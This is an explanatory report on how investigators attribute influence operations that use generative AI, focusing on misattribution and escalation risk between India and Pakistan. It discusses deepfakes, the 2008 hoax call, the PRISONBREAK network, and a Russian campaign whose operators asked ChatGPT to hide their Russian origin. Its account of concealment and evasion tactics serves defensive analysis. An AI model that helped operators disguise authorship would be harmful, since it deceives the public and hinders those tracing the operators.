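# Attribution and False-Flag Risk in AI-Generated Influence Operations Between Nuclear Rivals

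## What an influence operation is and why its author matters

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations against rival countries, and political parties, companies and private enthusiasts run them too. The operations usually rely on social media accounts under invented names, websites that pose as news outlets or charities, and helpers, some paid and some unwitting, who pass the material on. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, now supplies a good deal of that material.

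A Russian case shows the ordinary form of an influence operation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by a Ukrainian centre and a NATO-affiliated one in Riga, examined a false story that Ukrainian authorities had forcibly deported children to Spain and traced it to the website of the "Foundation for Combating Repression", nominally a non-profit. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group, had set up the foundation, but the site's registration listed its owner only as a "Private Person". This concealment matters to the definition of an influence operation. The study uses a looser definition, coordinated activity that shifts an audience's perceptions or behaviour to the influencer's benefit, which would also cover an advertising campaign.

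Authorship affects both how an act should be judged and how a government should respond to it. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) points out that joining a public debate is not illegal, and a citizen who repeats a false story out of conviction is exercising free speech. A foreign government that plants the same story through a front organisation is interfering in another country's politics. Smith and colleagues suggest that a diplomatic protest may fit where a state gave outsiders some informal support, while sanctions or legal action fit where the state's own staff did the work. A government that gets the author wrong may therefore punish somebody who did nothing, or punish a state for the work of private people.

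Operators hide behind false personas or false flags, which are easy to confuse. A false persona is an invented identity that conceals the operator without framing anyone in particular. For example, *हिंदू नामों से दंगा भड़काने की साजिश* (2026), a report in the Indian Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala, describes more than 100 accounts that used Hindu names and ties them to the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, though this accusation comes from one side of the dispute. A false flag is an operation designed to make the audience blame a specific other party. In November 2008, for example, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan held India responsible. South Asian politicians and commentators also use "false flag" for a physical attack that a government allegedly staged against its own people.

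A deepfake is video, image or audio, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. One appeared in November 2026, within a day of an attack in Kulgam, Kashmir, in which gunmen on motorcycles wounded three Indian paramilitary police. In it, the defence analyst Praful Bakshi seemed to call the attack a false flag meant to distract the public from pressure on Narendra Modi's government. The fact-checker Anika K (2026), in *Defence Expert Praful Bakshi Didn’t Call Kulgam Attack a ‘False Flag Operation’*, found the original interview, in which Bakshi lamented the attack, faulted Indian intelligence and made no such claim.

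Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who ran or ordered an operation. Smith and colleagues, for instance, judged with high confidence that the Russian state had supported, and perhaps coordinated, a campaign built around corruption stories. Misattribution means blaming the wrong actor, or blaming a government for what private people did. Escalation is a move by one side in a dispute to a more dangerous level of force or threat, such as India's strike on 10 May 2025 on Nur Khan, an air base close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces.

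### Four questions about one video

Suppose that during a tense week a forty-second clip spreads online of an Indian general telling his officers that at dawn troops will cross the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. Reporters and officials will ask who did this, which combines four separate questions.

Software flags the clip's voice as artificial, and a search turns up the original footage, a speech about army pensions. The clip is therefore fake, but nobody yet knows anything about how its maker produced it.

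Investigators may be able to identify the tool that made the audio. Some generators put a hidden signal, called a watermark, in their output, and the watermark might match a commercial voice-cloning service. But any paying customer could have used that service. If the maker used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, investigators might find no watermark, and no company would have a log of the request.

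The platform can identify who operated the accounts from their activity. Forty accounts posted the clip within three minutes, and all forty log in from the office of a marketing firm in a third country. This evidence does not depend on the tool used to make the clip, so the platform could have reached the same answer if the clip had been genuine footage with a false caption.

It is unclear who, if anyone, ordered the clip. The firm works for intelligence services, parties and businessmen, who pay through intermediaries. An agency may have commissioned the clip, but the firm's owner may equally have made it on their own initiative, out of patriotism.

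Investigators can establish each answer without knowing the next, and they need not work in that order. For example, a disgruntled employee could leak the contract before anyone had tested the audio. The usual error is to infer a later answer from an earlier one. If the clip came from a Chinese open-weight model, that would not be evidence that China's government was involved, because people everywhere use such models.

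One detection tool flagged the Bakshi video's audio as AI-made, and a second put the likelihood of AI-generated speech at 99.1 percent. These scores, and especially the original footage, establish that the video is synthetic, but they are not evidence of who uploaded it or why.

Official wording often blurs the last two questions. Pamment and Smith found that companies soften their attributions with phrases such as "individuals associated with" a government or party, and that writers use labels like "Kremlin-backed" without defining them. A reader cannot tell from such phrases whether a ministry ordered the work or some of its employees did it on their own. Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of attribution. An investigator may be able to identify only the country from which people worked, an organisation that may or may not have acted on government policy, an organisation that acted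 for a government, or, at best, the individuals and the authority above them. Two governments can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about which description fits.

### The rival pairs, and the case for India and Pakistan

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and three rivalries among them matter most here. The first is between the United States and Russia, which hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The two countries' treaty on strategic nuclear arms, New START, expired in February 2026. The second rivalry is between the United States and China, whose arsenal SIPRI puts at around 620 warheads and describes as the fastest-growing in the world. The third is between India, which has about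 190 warheads, and Pakistan, which has about 170, according to the SIPRI figures in National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026).

Disinformation has also played a part in nuclear tensions between the United States and Russia. In October 2022 Moscow alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the analyst Polina Sinovets's view that Vladimir Putin, whose troops were then struggling to withdraw from Kherson, spread the story to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. Moscow made the allegation openly, so the episode is a poor test of what happens when the author is in doubt.

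India and Pakistan offer a better one. Of the three pairs, only they have openly bombed each other's territory while both held nuclear weapons. They fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear devices. India bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, and in May 2025 the two exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days, the worst direct violence between them since Kargil (Kimball and Liang, 2025, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). Generative AI came into general use between the 2019 and 2025 crises, so the pair also allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

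India and Pakistan are also very close together, with about 690 kilometres between New Delhi and Islamabad. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at roughly 2.8 times the speed of sound, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, and would cover that distance in about twelve minutes. A launch from a forward base or an aircraft would take less time, and ballistic missiles are faster. American and Russian leaders would have about half an hour's warning of missiles launched from each other's territory. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, has said that when a BrahMos was heading for Nur Khan, the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it might carry a nuclear warhead, as reported in NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. Sanaullah had reason to dramatise the danger, and his figure covers one missile near its target. Even so, investigating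 a network of fake accounts takes far longer than that.

Covert online networks have worked on behalf of both India and Pakistan. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, found that disinformation rose steadily across platforms during the May 2025 fighting. One of the first deepfakes of the conflict showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*.

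The choice has a drawback. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, studied five India–Pakistan crises and concluded that Cold War logic does not apply to the two countries. If so, lessons from South Asia may not carry over to Washington and Moscow, or to Washington and Beijing, either.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that AI makes attribution harder. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, security analyst Herb Lin writes that language models require far less expertise than earlier methods of producing such content, so more people can do the work. Having more possible authors should make the real one harder to identify. Automation may also remove human traces. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI agents, without human guidance, came to amplify one another's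 posts much as real influence campaigns do, and did so more tightly as the researchers gave them more structure for working as a team. But that experiment bears on how hard such campaigns are to detect, which is a different problem from identifying who runs them. AI could also make attribution easier, since a company that hosts a model can keep a record of who asked it for what.

The second claim is that misattribution can cause escalation between nuclear-armed states. Lin, whom Drollette quotes, sees a "significant possibility" that AI will raise the risk of nuclear escalation by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts and shortening the time for decisions. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, goes further and argues that AI-enabled disinformation could easily have turned the 2025 crisis into an extended conflict, possibly with a nuclear confrontation.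 Wan is judging something that did not happen, and SIPRI, which published the paper, also notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

Wan's argument has a more basic problem as support for the second claim. The fakes he has in mind were false reports of successful strikes and captured territory. They were dangerous because somebody might believe them, and it hardly mattered whether that person knew who had made them.

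### Mistaking the author and believing the content

A leader can mistake a fake for the real thing, or recognize it as a fake and blame the wrong author. A Pakistani leader who believes the invented clip of the Indian general, described earlier, will expect an invasion at dawn and may move troops to meet it. He has not misattributed the clip, because he does not think anyone forged it. An Indian leader who knows the clip is a forgery may misattribute it to Pakistan's intelligence service and retaliate, when the real author was the owner of a marketing firm.

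The 2008 telephone call involved both mistakes, one after the other. On 28 November, two days after gunmen began their attack on Mumbai, a caller reached President Asif Ali Zardari, said he was the Indian foreign minister Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, the air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition, and a senior security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops to the Indian border. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, rang Mukherjee, who denied making the call. About a day after the call, the tension was easing.

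Up to that point the trouble came from believing the content, which in an impersonation includes the speaker's false identity. Pakistan's leaders were wrong about who was talking, but they were not yet blaming anyone for a hoax. Later, some senior Pakistani officials accepted that Mukherjee had not called but decided that somebody in his ministry had, because the caller ID showed a Delhi number. The information minister said publicly that the call came from a "verified" ministry line, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). India's own account was inconsistent. According to American diplomatic cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian official told the Americans on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, but withdrew the statement two days later.

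A year later, investigators gave a different answer in Dawn's *Jailed militant’s hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*. They named Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, who had a smuggled phone with a British SIM card. By their account, he had first called Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and the call from the Indian ministry's number came from Indian officials checking up on him. The evidence that seemed to incriminate India therefore resulted from India's own caution. This attribution is not certain either, because the investigators are anonymous and Pakistan's military spokesman doubted their claim that Sheikh had also got through to the army chief.

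Pakistan armed its aircraft before anyone had answered these questions, because its leaders believed the threat. The tension eased once Rice had asked Mukherjee whether he had made the threat, long before anyone publicly named the caller.

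## How investigators work out who is behind an operation

Investigators usually start with a few accounts that look odd together. They search for the rest of the network, gather evidence about who runs it, test that evidence against rival explanations and decide how much they can say in public. One case from June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war, shows all these steps. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries are not nuclear rivals, but the researchers who investigated the case published their reasoning in unusual detail.

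### From a lead to a network

Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University, in the United States, noticed 37 accounts on X that posted at the same hours, through the same desktop version of the site, with identical strings of hashtags. Their profile pictures were stolen or showed no recognisable person. All 37 were created in 2023, and almost all posted nothing until January 2025. Linvill took the list to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 50 accounts and named the network PRISONBREAK. The accounts posed as ordinary Iranians and urged others to overthrow their government, often with AI-made video.

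On 23 June Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. At 12:05 p.m., while the strikes were still under way, a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-made video of the prison's entrance blowing up. Several news organisations republished it as real. Other accounts in the network then called on people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

Even deciding which accounts belong to a network takes judgement. One account outside the original PRISONBREAK list featured an AI-generated woman reporter and promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians. It had registered with a different kind of email address from the PRISONBREAK accounts, but it posted its own AI-made video of Evin in flames four minutes after they posted theirs. Fittarelli and colleagues also examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of the account's messages. Seventy appeared to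 sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. They concluded with medium confidence that the account and the network were at least partly coordinated. Medium confidence seems right, because engagement sellers have many customers and two unrelated clients could end up with the same 70 accounts.

Grouping accounts does not identify the people who run them. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, treats these as separate tasks. Its fourth report on foreign information manipulation and interference (EEAS, 2026) uses the term "information manipulation set" for the accounts, tools and habits that make up a persistent operation's digital footprint. Analysts presume that these come from one actor, even if they do not know who that is. They can add to a set by matching features, but to name the actor they need evidence connecting the set to a person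 or organisation.

### The kinds of evidence

Pamment and Smith, whose 2022 framework many investigators now use, sort evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types, and count what the posts say as contextual. It helps to assess the content separately, because it is much easier to copy than the political situation around an operation.

**Technical evidence** consists of the traces an operator leaves in machines and records, such as the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the device, the registration of a website and the card that paid for an advertisement. Operators can disguise much of this. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's IP address with another, often in a different country. Payments are harder to hide, but Smith and colleagues note that outside investigators rarely see them.

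A single technical match is often weak evidence that two sites have the same operator. The website of Prigozhin's "Foundation for Combating Repression" shared its IP address with about 1,700 other sites, which is common with cheap hosting. To avoid this problem when looking for substitute websites of RT, the Russian state broadcaster that the EU banned in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, required at least two technical matches before counting a site as RT's. A shared Google Analytics code was especially useful because it means that a single account receives the visitor statistics for both sites.

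Small matches between networks can add up to an attribution, as an Iranian case shows. In 2018 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed a network called Liberty Front Press, which had been active since 2013. Over the following years it removed other networks that resembled the first. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) revises the company's account and treats all of them as one campaign, which Citizen Lab had earlier named Endless Mayfly. It attributes the campaign to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian propaganda group under US sanctions.

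The campaign's websites had long relied on one small Iranian hosting company and a narrow range of IP addresses. In early 2024 many of them moved to new addresses at the same time, apparently to escape notice, but the simultaneous move showed that they were connected. Newer sites also reused analytics codes, software add-ons and page footers. Each of these is ordinary, but Meta searched the public web and found the combination extremely rare. The search also led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the original Liberty Front Press network. Meta found the designer's technical traces on sites aimed at the 2024 US election.

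The designer is the most valuable find because it connects the machines to a person. A sceptic would question that link, since web designers work for more than one client. Meta's case is persuasive because the designer, the hosting and the joint move all fit one long-running operation, and any other explanation would require several coincidences.

**Behavioural evidence** concerns how accounts act. PRISONBREAK's posting picked up at about 9 a.m. Israeli time and tailed off after 6 p.m. At least three quarters of the posts came through X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. About 99.5 percent of the posts dated from January 2025 or later. About half the accounts had registered with addresses from a single obscure email domain. Based on this evidence, Fittarelli and colleagues had high confidence that a professional team ran the network.

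The same facts are much weaker evidence of where the team was. Its hours fit an office day in Israel, but also one in Eastern Europe or parts of East Africa. An operator anywhere might keep Tehran hours to reach readers in Tehran, though it would then have had good reason to keep posting into the evening, when people are at home.

**Content evidence** covers language, themes and images. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy and tariffs. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. They often asked for the kinds of assessment that Chinese public security offices need, such as how likely a protest or a school-bullying case was to stir up public opinion. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for commenters who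 flood a platform. OpenAI concluded that the accounts had probably originated in China and supported the Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution the users worked for.

An X account that posted one of these cartoons had also posted images attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Accounts from another covert Chinese operation, which OpenAI calls "Nine-emdash Line", had shared the same images earlier. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to prove that the two operations were connected, though it thought the images strengthened the impression that several groups on X were amplifying Chinese influence efforts. OpenAI was right to be cautious, because anyone can copy a public image, and two separate teams that favour Beijing would probably choose similar ones.

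OpenAI did link the tariff campaign to a second set of X accounts, which had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. These accounts reposted the campaign's material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within hours of each other. Most of the accounts were new and had almost no followers, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI judged that the two groups probably belonged to one network. However, a hired amplification service with two customers could leave a similar trail, and OpenAI had an interest in the answer because it was the target of the false claims.

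**Contextual evidence** is about the political situation and who gains from an operation. Pamment and Smith find it useful to ask who benefits, but warn that the answer can mislead because operators can design a campaign to look like somebody else's work. Several governments may also want the same outcome. Context is stronger evidence when an operation fits events that few people could have foreseen. Human Rights Watch places the strikes on Evin between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m., and PRISONBREAK's video appeared at 12:05, a minute before the earliest genuine footage of the aftermath that Fittarelli and colleagues could find on X. They infer that the operators probably knew of the attack in advance. They concede that a professional team might have made the video quickly without any warning, and this becomes more plausible as video generators get faster.

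### Who can see the evidence

No investigator sees all the evidence. Pamment and Smith distinguish open sources, which anyone can use, from the proprietary data that companies hold and the classified data that governments hold. AI companies have since become important holders of proprietary data.

| Investigator | Has access to | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Logins, devices, email addresses, advertising payments, private groups | Activity on other services, and payments made elsewhere |
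| AI company | Prompts, the language users write in, account details, the material generated | Most of what happens to the material afterwards, and any use of open-weight models |
| Government | Intercepted communications, informants, company data obtained by warrant | Freedom to publish without exposing its sources |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, posting times, website records, company registers | Logins, devices and most payments |

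Outsiders therefore depend heavily on companies. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's and ten added evidence to an outside attribution. Often a platform tells a few trusted research teams about a network shortly before it removes the accounts. The teams then look for public examples, but they do not see the technical data behind the platform's conclusion. Once the accounts are gone, other researchers can check nothing unless they had already saved the posts. Several reports that name the same government may therefore all rest on one company's finding.

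Governments give outsiders even less to check. Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election was unusually detailed, yet Pamment and Smith found that 46 percent of its section on influence operations was blacked out to some extent. The investigators with the most access to evidence therefore tend to publish the least proof. This matters between hostile states, which have little reason to take each other's word.

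Uneven access to platform data also skews the general picture of influence operations. In the incidents EEAS examined in 2025, 88 percent of the recorded content was on X. EEAS attributes this partly to the fake networks there and partly to X's data being easier to obtain than those of other large platforms.

### Weighing the evidence

Investigators need some way of judging how much a given clue should change their minds. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, supplies one. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

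posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new clue is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

In an invented example, a government discovers a network of accounts that pose as its own citizens. Its analysts suspect the rival state next door, meaning either its government or private people there acting on their own. The alternative is a third party from elsewhere. Based on the rival's past conduct, the analysts put the prior odds that the rival is responsible at 4:1, or 80 percent. They then find a language slip, a phrase that is common in the rival country and rare elsewhere. They estimate that the probability of such a slip is 0.6 if the rival is responsible and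 0.05 if a third party is.

likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.05 = 12

posterior odds = 4 × 12 = 48, or 48:1

Odds of 48:1 correspond to a probability of 48/49, about 98 percent.

The clue is strong because a third party would leave such a slip far less often than the rival's operators would, even though those operators would leave none 40 percent of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the 0.05 probability for third parties, which has to allow for those that employ people from the rival country and those that plant the phrase on purpose.

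The prior odds matter as well. Had the analysts started with odds of 1:4 that the rival was responsible, the same slip would have raised them only to 3:1, or 75 percent. The published record of past cases, the natural source for prior odds, is lopsided. Pamment and Smith found Russia-based actors named far more often than any others, and suspect that this reflects how well investigators know Russian methods and how much attention they give them. Analysts who take their prior odds from this record will tend to attribute new operations to the same actors.

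Further clues multiply the odds in the same way if they are independent of one another. Suppose the accounts are also active during office hours in the rival's time zone, and the analysts think this is twice as likely if the rival is responsible as if it is not. The odds would rise to 96:1. But if a third party had hired freelancers in the rival country, that would explain both the slip and the office hours, and treating them as separate clues would count one fact twice. Björn Palmertz, a Swedish researcher who has worked on a newer version of Pamment and Smith's framework, recommends combining different categories of evidence over relying on any one indicator. This is worthwhile when the categories are independent.

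### Three explanations for PRISONBREAK

Citizen Lab weighed its evidence without putting numbers on it, using a technique from the CIA called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the plausible explanations and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one. Citizen Lab considered whether the Israeli government ran PRISONBREAK, directly or through a contractor, or whether an American agency or some other government did.

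Citizen Lab judged that all ten items of evidence fit an Israeli operation. Three fit an American operation, one contradicted it, and six were inconclusive. Five contradicted the explanation that another government was responsible. One of these was the synchronised posting. Another was that Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake Evin video about an hour after it first appeared and never withdrew the post.

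Two of the ten items, the professional use of AI and the consistent use of Persian, fit all three explanations about equally well (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so they don't help investigators choose between them. Two others, advance knowledge of Israeli attacks and posts synchronised with them, overlap a good deal because the researchers inferred the advance knowledge largely from the timing of the posts. The case against Israel therefore rests on fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence.

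Citizen Lab's analysis is weakest on the American explanation. It rates that explanation "medium-high" in likelihood and the Israeli one "high", which makes little sense if the two are mutually exclusive and the ratings are probabilities. In its discussion, Citizen Lab also describes the foreign minister's repost, the Middle Eastern posting hours and the promotion of a pro-Israeli account as inconsistent with American responsibility, but its item-by-item comparison marks all three as ambiguous. The comparison seems fairer, since an American agency working closely with Israel could have produced any of them. Citizen Lab's overall conclusion is suitably limited. It considers an Israeli agency or its contractor the most likely operator, but finds that the available evidence does not settle the matter.

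### Confidence levels

Investigators usually state how confident they are in an attribution. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts Pamment and Smith's framework, takes its definitions of confidence levels from American intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means that the information is good, or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement "still carries a risk of being wrong". Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but too thin or too little corroborated to justify higher confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary.

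These definitions grade the basis for a judgement, not its probability. The analysts in the invented example reached 98 percent, but if they guessed the 0.05, they should report that the rival is very probably responsible and that they have low confidence in this judgement. A minister who hears only the 98 percent will think the finding is much firmer than it is.

Confidence grades do not have fixed meanings. Smith and colleagues compare several scales, and a probability of 70 percent is "high" confidence on the one they list for Microsoft but "medium" on the one used with STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. Two governments could therefore exchange findings marked "high confidence" and mean different things by the label.

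### From a country to a government

Most of the evidence described so far concerns where the operators are, but another government cares most about who gave the orders. Published attributions connect the two with a small set of phrases.

"Originated in country X" is a claim about location. Logins, working hours and language can support it, as they did in OpenAI's tariff case, but it does not establish whether the operators were officials, contractors or enthusiasts. An accurate location can also mislead. Meta found freelance social media managers in several African countries who ran pages promoting Russian interests, and believes that most did not know they were probably working for people in Russia. An investigator who stopped at the freelancers' location would have attributed the pages to Africa and missed the probable link to Russia.

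Investigators need evidence that identifies someone, such as the web designer in the Endless Mayfly case, before they can link an operation to individuals or an organisation in a country. To say that the country's government directed the operation, they need evidence of instructions, such as a contract, a salary or an intercepted order. Meta says only that IUVM has close ties to the Iranian government. The US government goes further, saying that Iran's Revolutionary Guards own or control the group, and sanctioned it on that ground. A reader who uses data from Meta's servers to trace the campaign to the Iranian state is therefore relying, for the last step, on a government that the campaign had targeted.

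Smith and colleagues distinguish more degrees of state involvement, using a scale that the American scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. A state may ignore an operation, encourage it, shape it through informal contacts, coordinate it, order it, or carry it out with its own staff. Healey also includes rogue officials who act without their government's approval. Analysts can often tell from public sources whether officials repeat an operation's stories, and such repetition helps to show encouragement. Proof that a state ordered an operation, or that rogue officials ran it, is usually in private or secret records.

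In the invented example, the last step, from people in the rival country to their government, can halve the probability. Suppose that the government orders about half of the networks of this kind that people in its country run, and that the language slip is equally likely whether or not it gave the order. The chance that people in the rival country run the network is 98 percent, but the chance that their government ordered it is only about 49 percent. An official who reads "98 percent" as a finding against the government doubles the probability that it gave the order, without any new evidence.

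This gap helps explain why so many cases stay open. EEAS examined 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29 percent to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with networks it had already tied to one of those states. It also sorted about 3,000 of the most active channels by their relation to a state. Official and state-controlled outlets made up 9.5 percent, and another 4.5 percent had hidden links to a state. The remaining 86 percent were state-aligned, meaning they behaved like the others and served the same aims. The EU's EUvsDisinfo project cautions that a state-aligned channel cannot necessarily be attributed to a state.

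### The decision to publish

Investigators who have reached a conclusion must still decide whether to announce it, so Pamment and Smith include a legal and ethical assessment in their framework. Researchers may face libel suits or personal threats. A company may worry about losing access to a market or provoking hostile regulation, and a government may not want to endanger an informant or an unrelated negotiation. According to press reports that Pamment and Smith cite, the EEAS softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation in April 2020 after diplomatic pressure from Beijing. A government's or platform's silence is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know who was responsible.

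Publication also takes time. Citizen Lab's findings on PRISONBREAK came out in October 2025, more than three months after the bombing of Evin Prison and the ceasefire a day later. The researchers say they could not confirm who the operators were because they lacked data such as the accounts' metadata, which X does not share with outsiders. They sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September and had received no reply when they published.

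## What generative AI hides and what it reveals

Generative AI changes the content of an influence operation far more than the accounts, money and machines behind it. It can write fluent text in languages the operators speak badly, word one message in hundreds of ways and generate faces of people who don't exist. Operators who use a commercial chatbot also leave a new kind of evidence, because the company that runs it can see their accounts and requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that shows both effects.

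### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. Its website, which dates from February 2025, offers research papers, country reports and a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that ranks nearly 200 countries by how independent they supposedly are. The United States comes first and Russia fourth. The site also lists hundreds of experts. One of them, a vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, told the newsroom of the Czech journalist Josef Šlerka that he had nothing to do with the institute (*International Burke Institute*, 2026). At least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also appeared on the site, but none had heard of the institute, according to the Council's Jessica Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

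OpenAI traced some AI-generated social media posts to a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so the users connected through VPNs. They wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for comments, mostly in English, that promoted the institute on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

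That instruction was strong evidence against them, because Russian speakers have an obvious reason to give it and few other people do, unless somebody expected OpenAI to read the request and wanted to frame Russia. The users' other requests make a frame-up less likely. One user had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what those channels were posting.

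The institute's website also exposed the operators, though ChatGPT had not written its articles. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site credited to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, but its real authors included a Kate Hooper. Another article, about Germany, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals a traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that somebody had probably drafted the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. The phrase alone would not have pointed to Russia in particular, but the Russian prompts did.

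OpenAI passed its information to Meta, which found and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the network had links to people in Russia and had spent about $6,400 on advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. On Instagram, the operators invented analysts, journalists and former government employees, each with an AI-generated profile photo and AI-generated videos of that person talking to the camera. They also posted fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

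OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have been partners, hired help, or people who believed the institute was genuine. An investigator who began with them could easily have concluded that the whole operation was based in Israel.

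The institute denied the allegations and said it had chosen Tel Aviv deliberately, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. Brandt points out that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta named an organisation behind the Burke Institute. One candidate is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm. Šlerka describes leaked documents in which the agency planned influence operations as early as 2024. *Projects 2026*, a translation published on the blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gives one of the agency's plans. The plan's first item is a "Think Tank" with an English website already online and technical work on concealment under way, which fits the Burke Institute well. But other Russian organisations invent research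 bodies too. Meta attributes a campaign that used a fictitious polling institute in Moldova to ANO Dialog, a group founded by Moscow's city government. The plan therefore makes it more likely that the agency created the Burke Institute, but does not prove it.

### Clues that AI weakens

Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concludes from the Burke case that AI helps operators produce targeted content at scale and "complicate attribution". This fits the posts, which lacked the language mistakes that once exposed such campaigns. It fits the case as a whole less well, because the investigation began with the operators' use of AI. AI's effect on attribution depends on the kind of evidence.

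| Clue | Effect of generative AI | What may still give operators away |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Few remain in polished text | Text they did not polish |
| Copied text | Every post can have its own wording | Shared messages, links and posting times |
| Stolen profile photos | Invented faces replace them | Little; signs of AI imagery do not identify its maker |
| Large staff | Fewer people can run more accounts | Managers, contractors, leaked files |
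| Logins, devices, websites | Little change | Reused machines, numbers and hosting |
| Payments | Little change | Cards, currencies, shared contractors |
| Timing | Accounts can keep more human hours | Coordination between accounts |
| Prompts | A new source of evidence | Nothing, if operators run the model themselves |

**Language** is now a much weaker clue to where an author comes from. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, from the American contractor Two Six Technologies, covers X accounts that push pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material while hiding who runs them. The median pro-Russian account used two languages in 2024 and six by 2026, which the company thinks is probably due to AI translation. Few ordinary people post in six languages, so using that many may make an account easier to spot even as it makes it harder to tell where its author comes from.

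Copied text used to make a network easy to find, because searching for one sentence would bring up every account that had posted it. Alethea's *How Generative AI Is Being Used and Confused by Inauthentic Influence Campaigns* describes at least 400 accounts on X that used a language model to reword the same messages in support of the second Trump administration, so that kind of search no longer works on them. This hurts detection more than attribution, because identical wording only linked accounts to each other and did not show who ran them.

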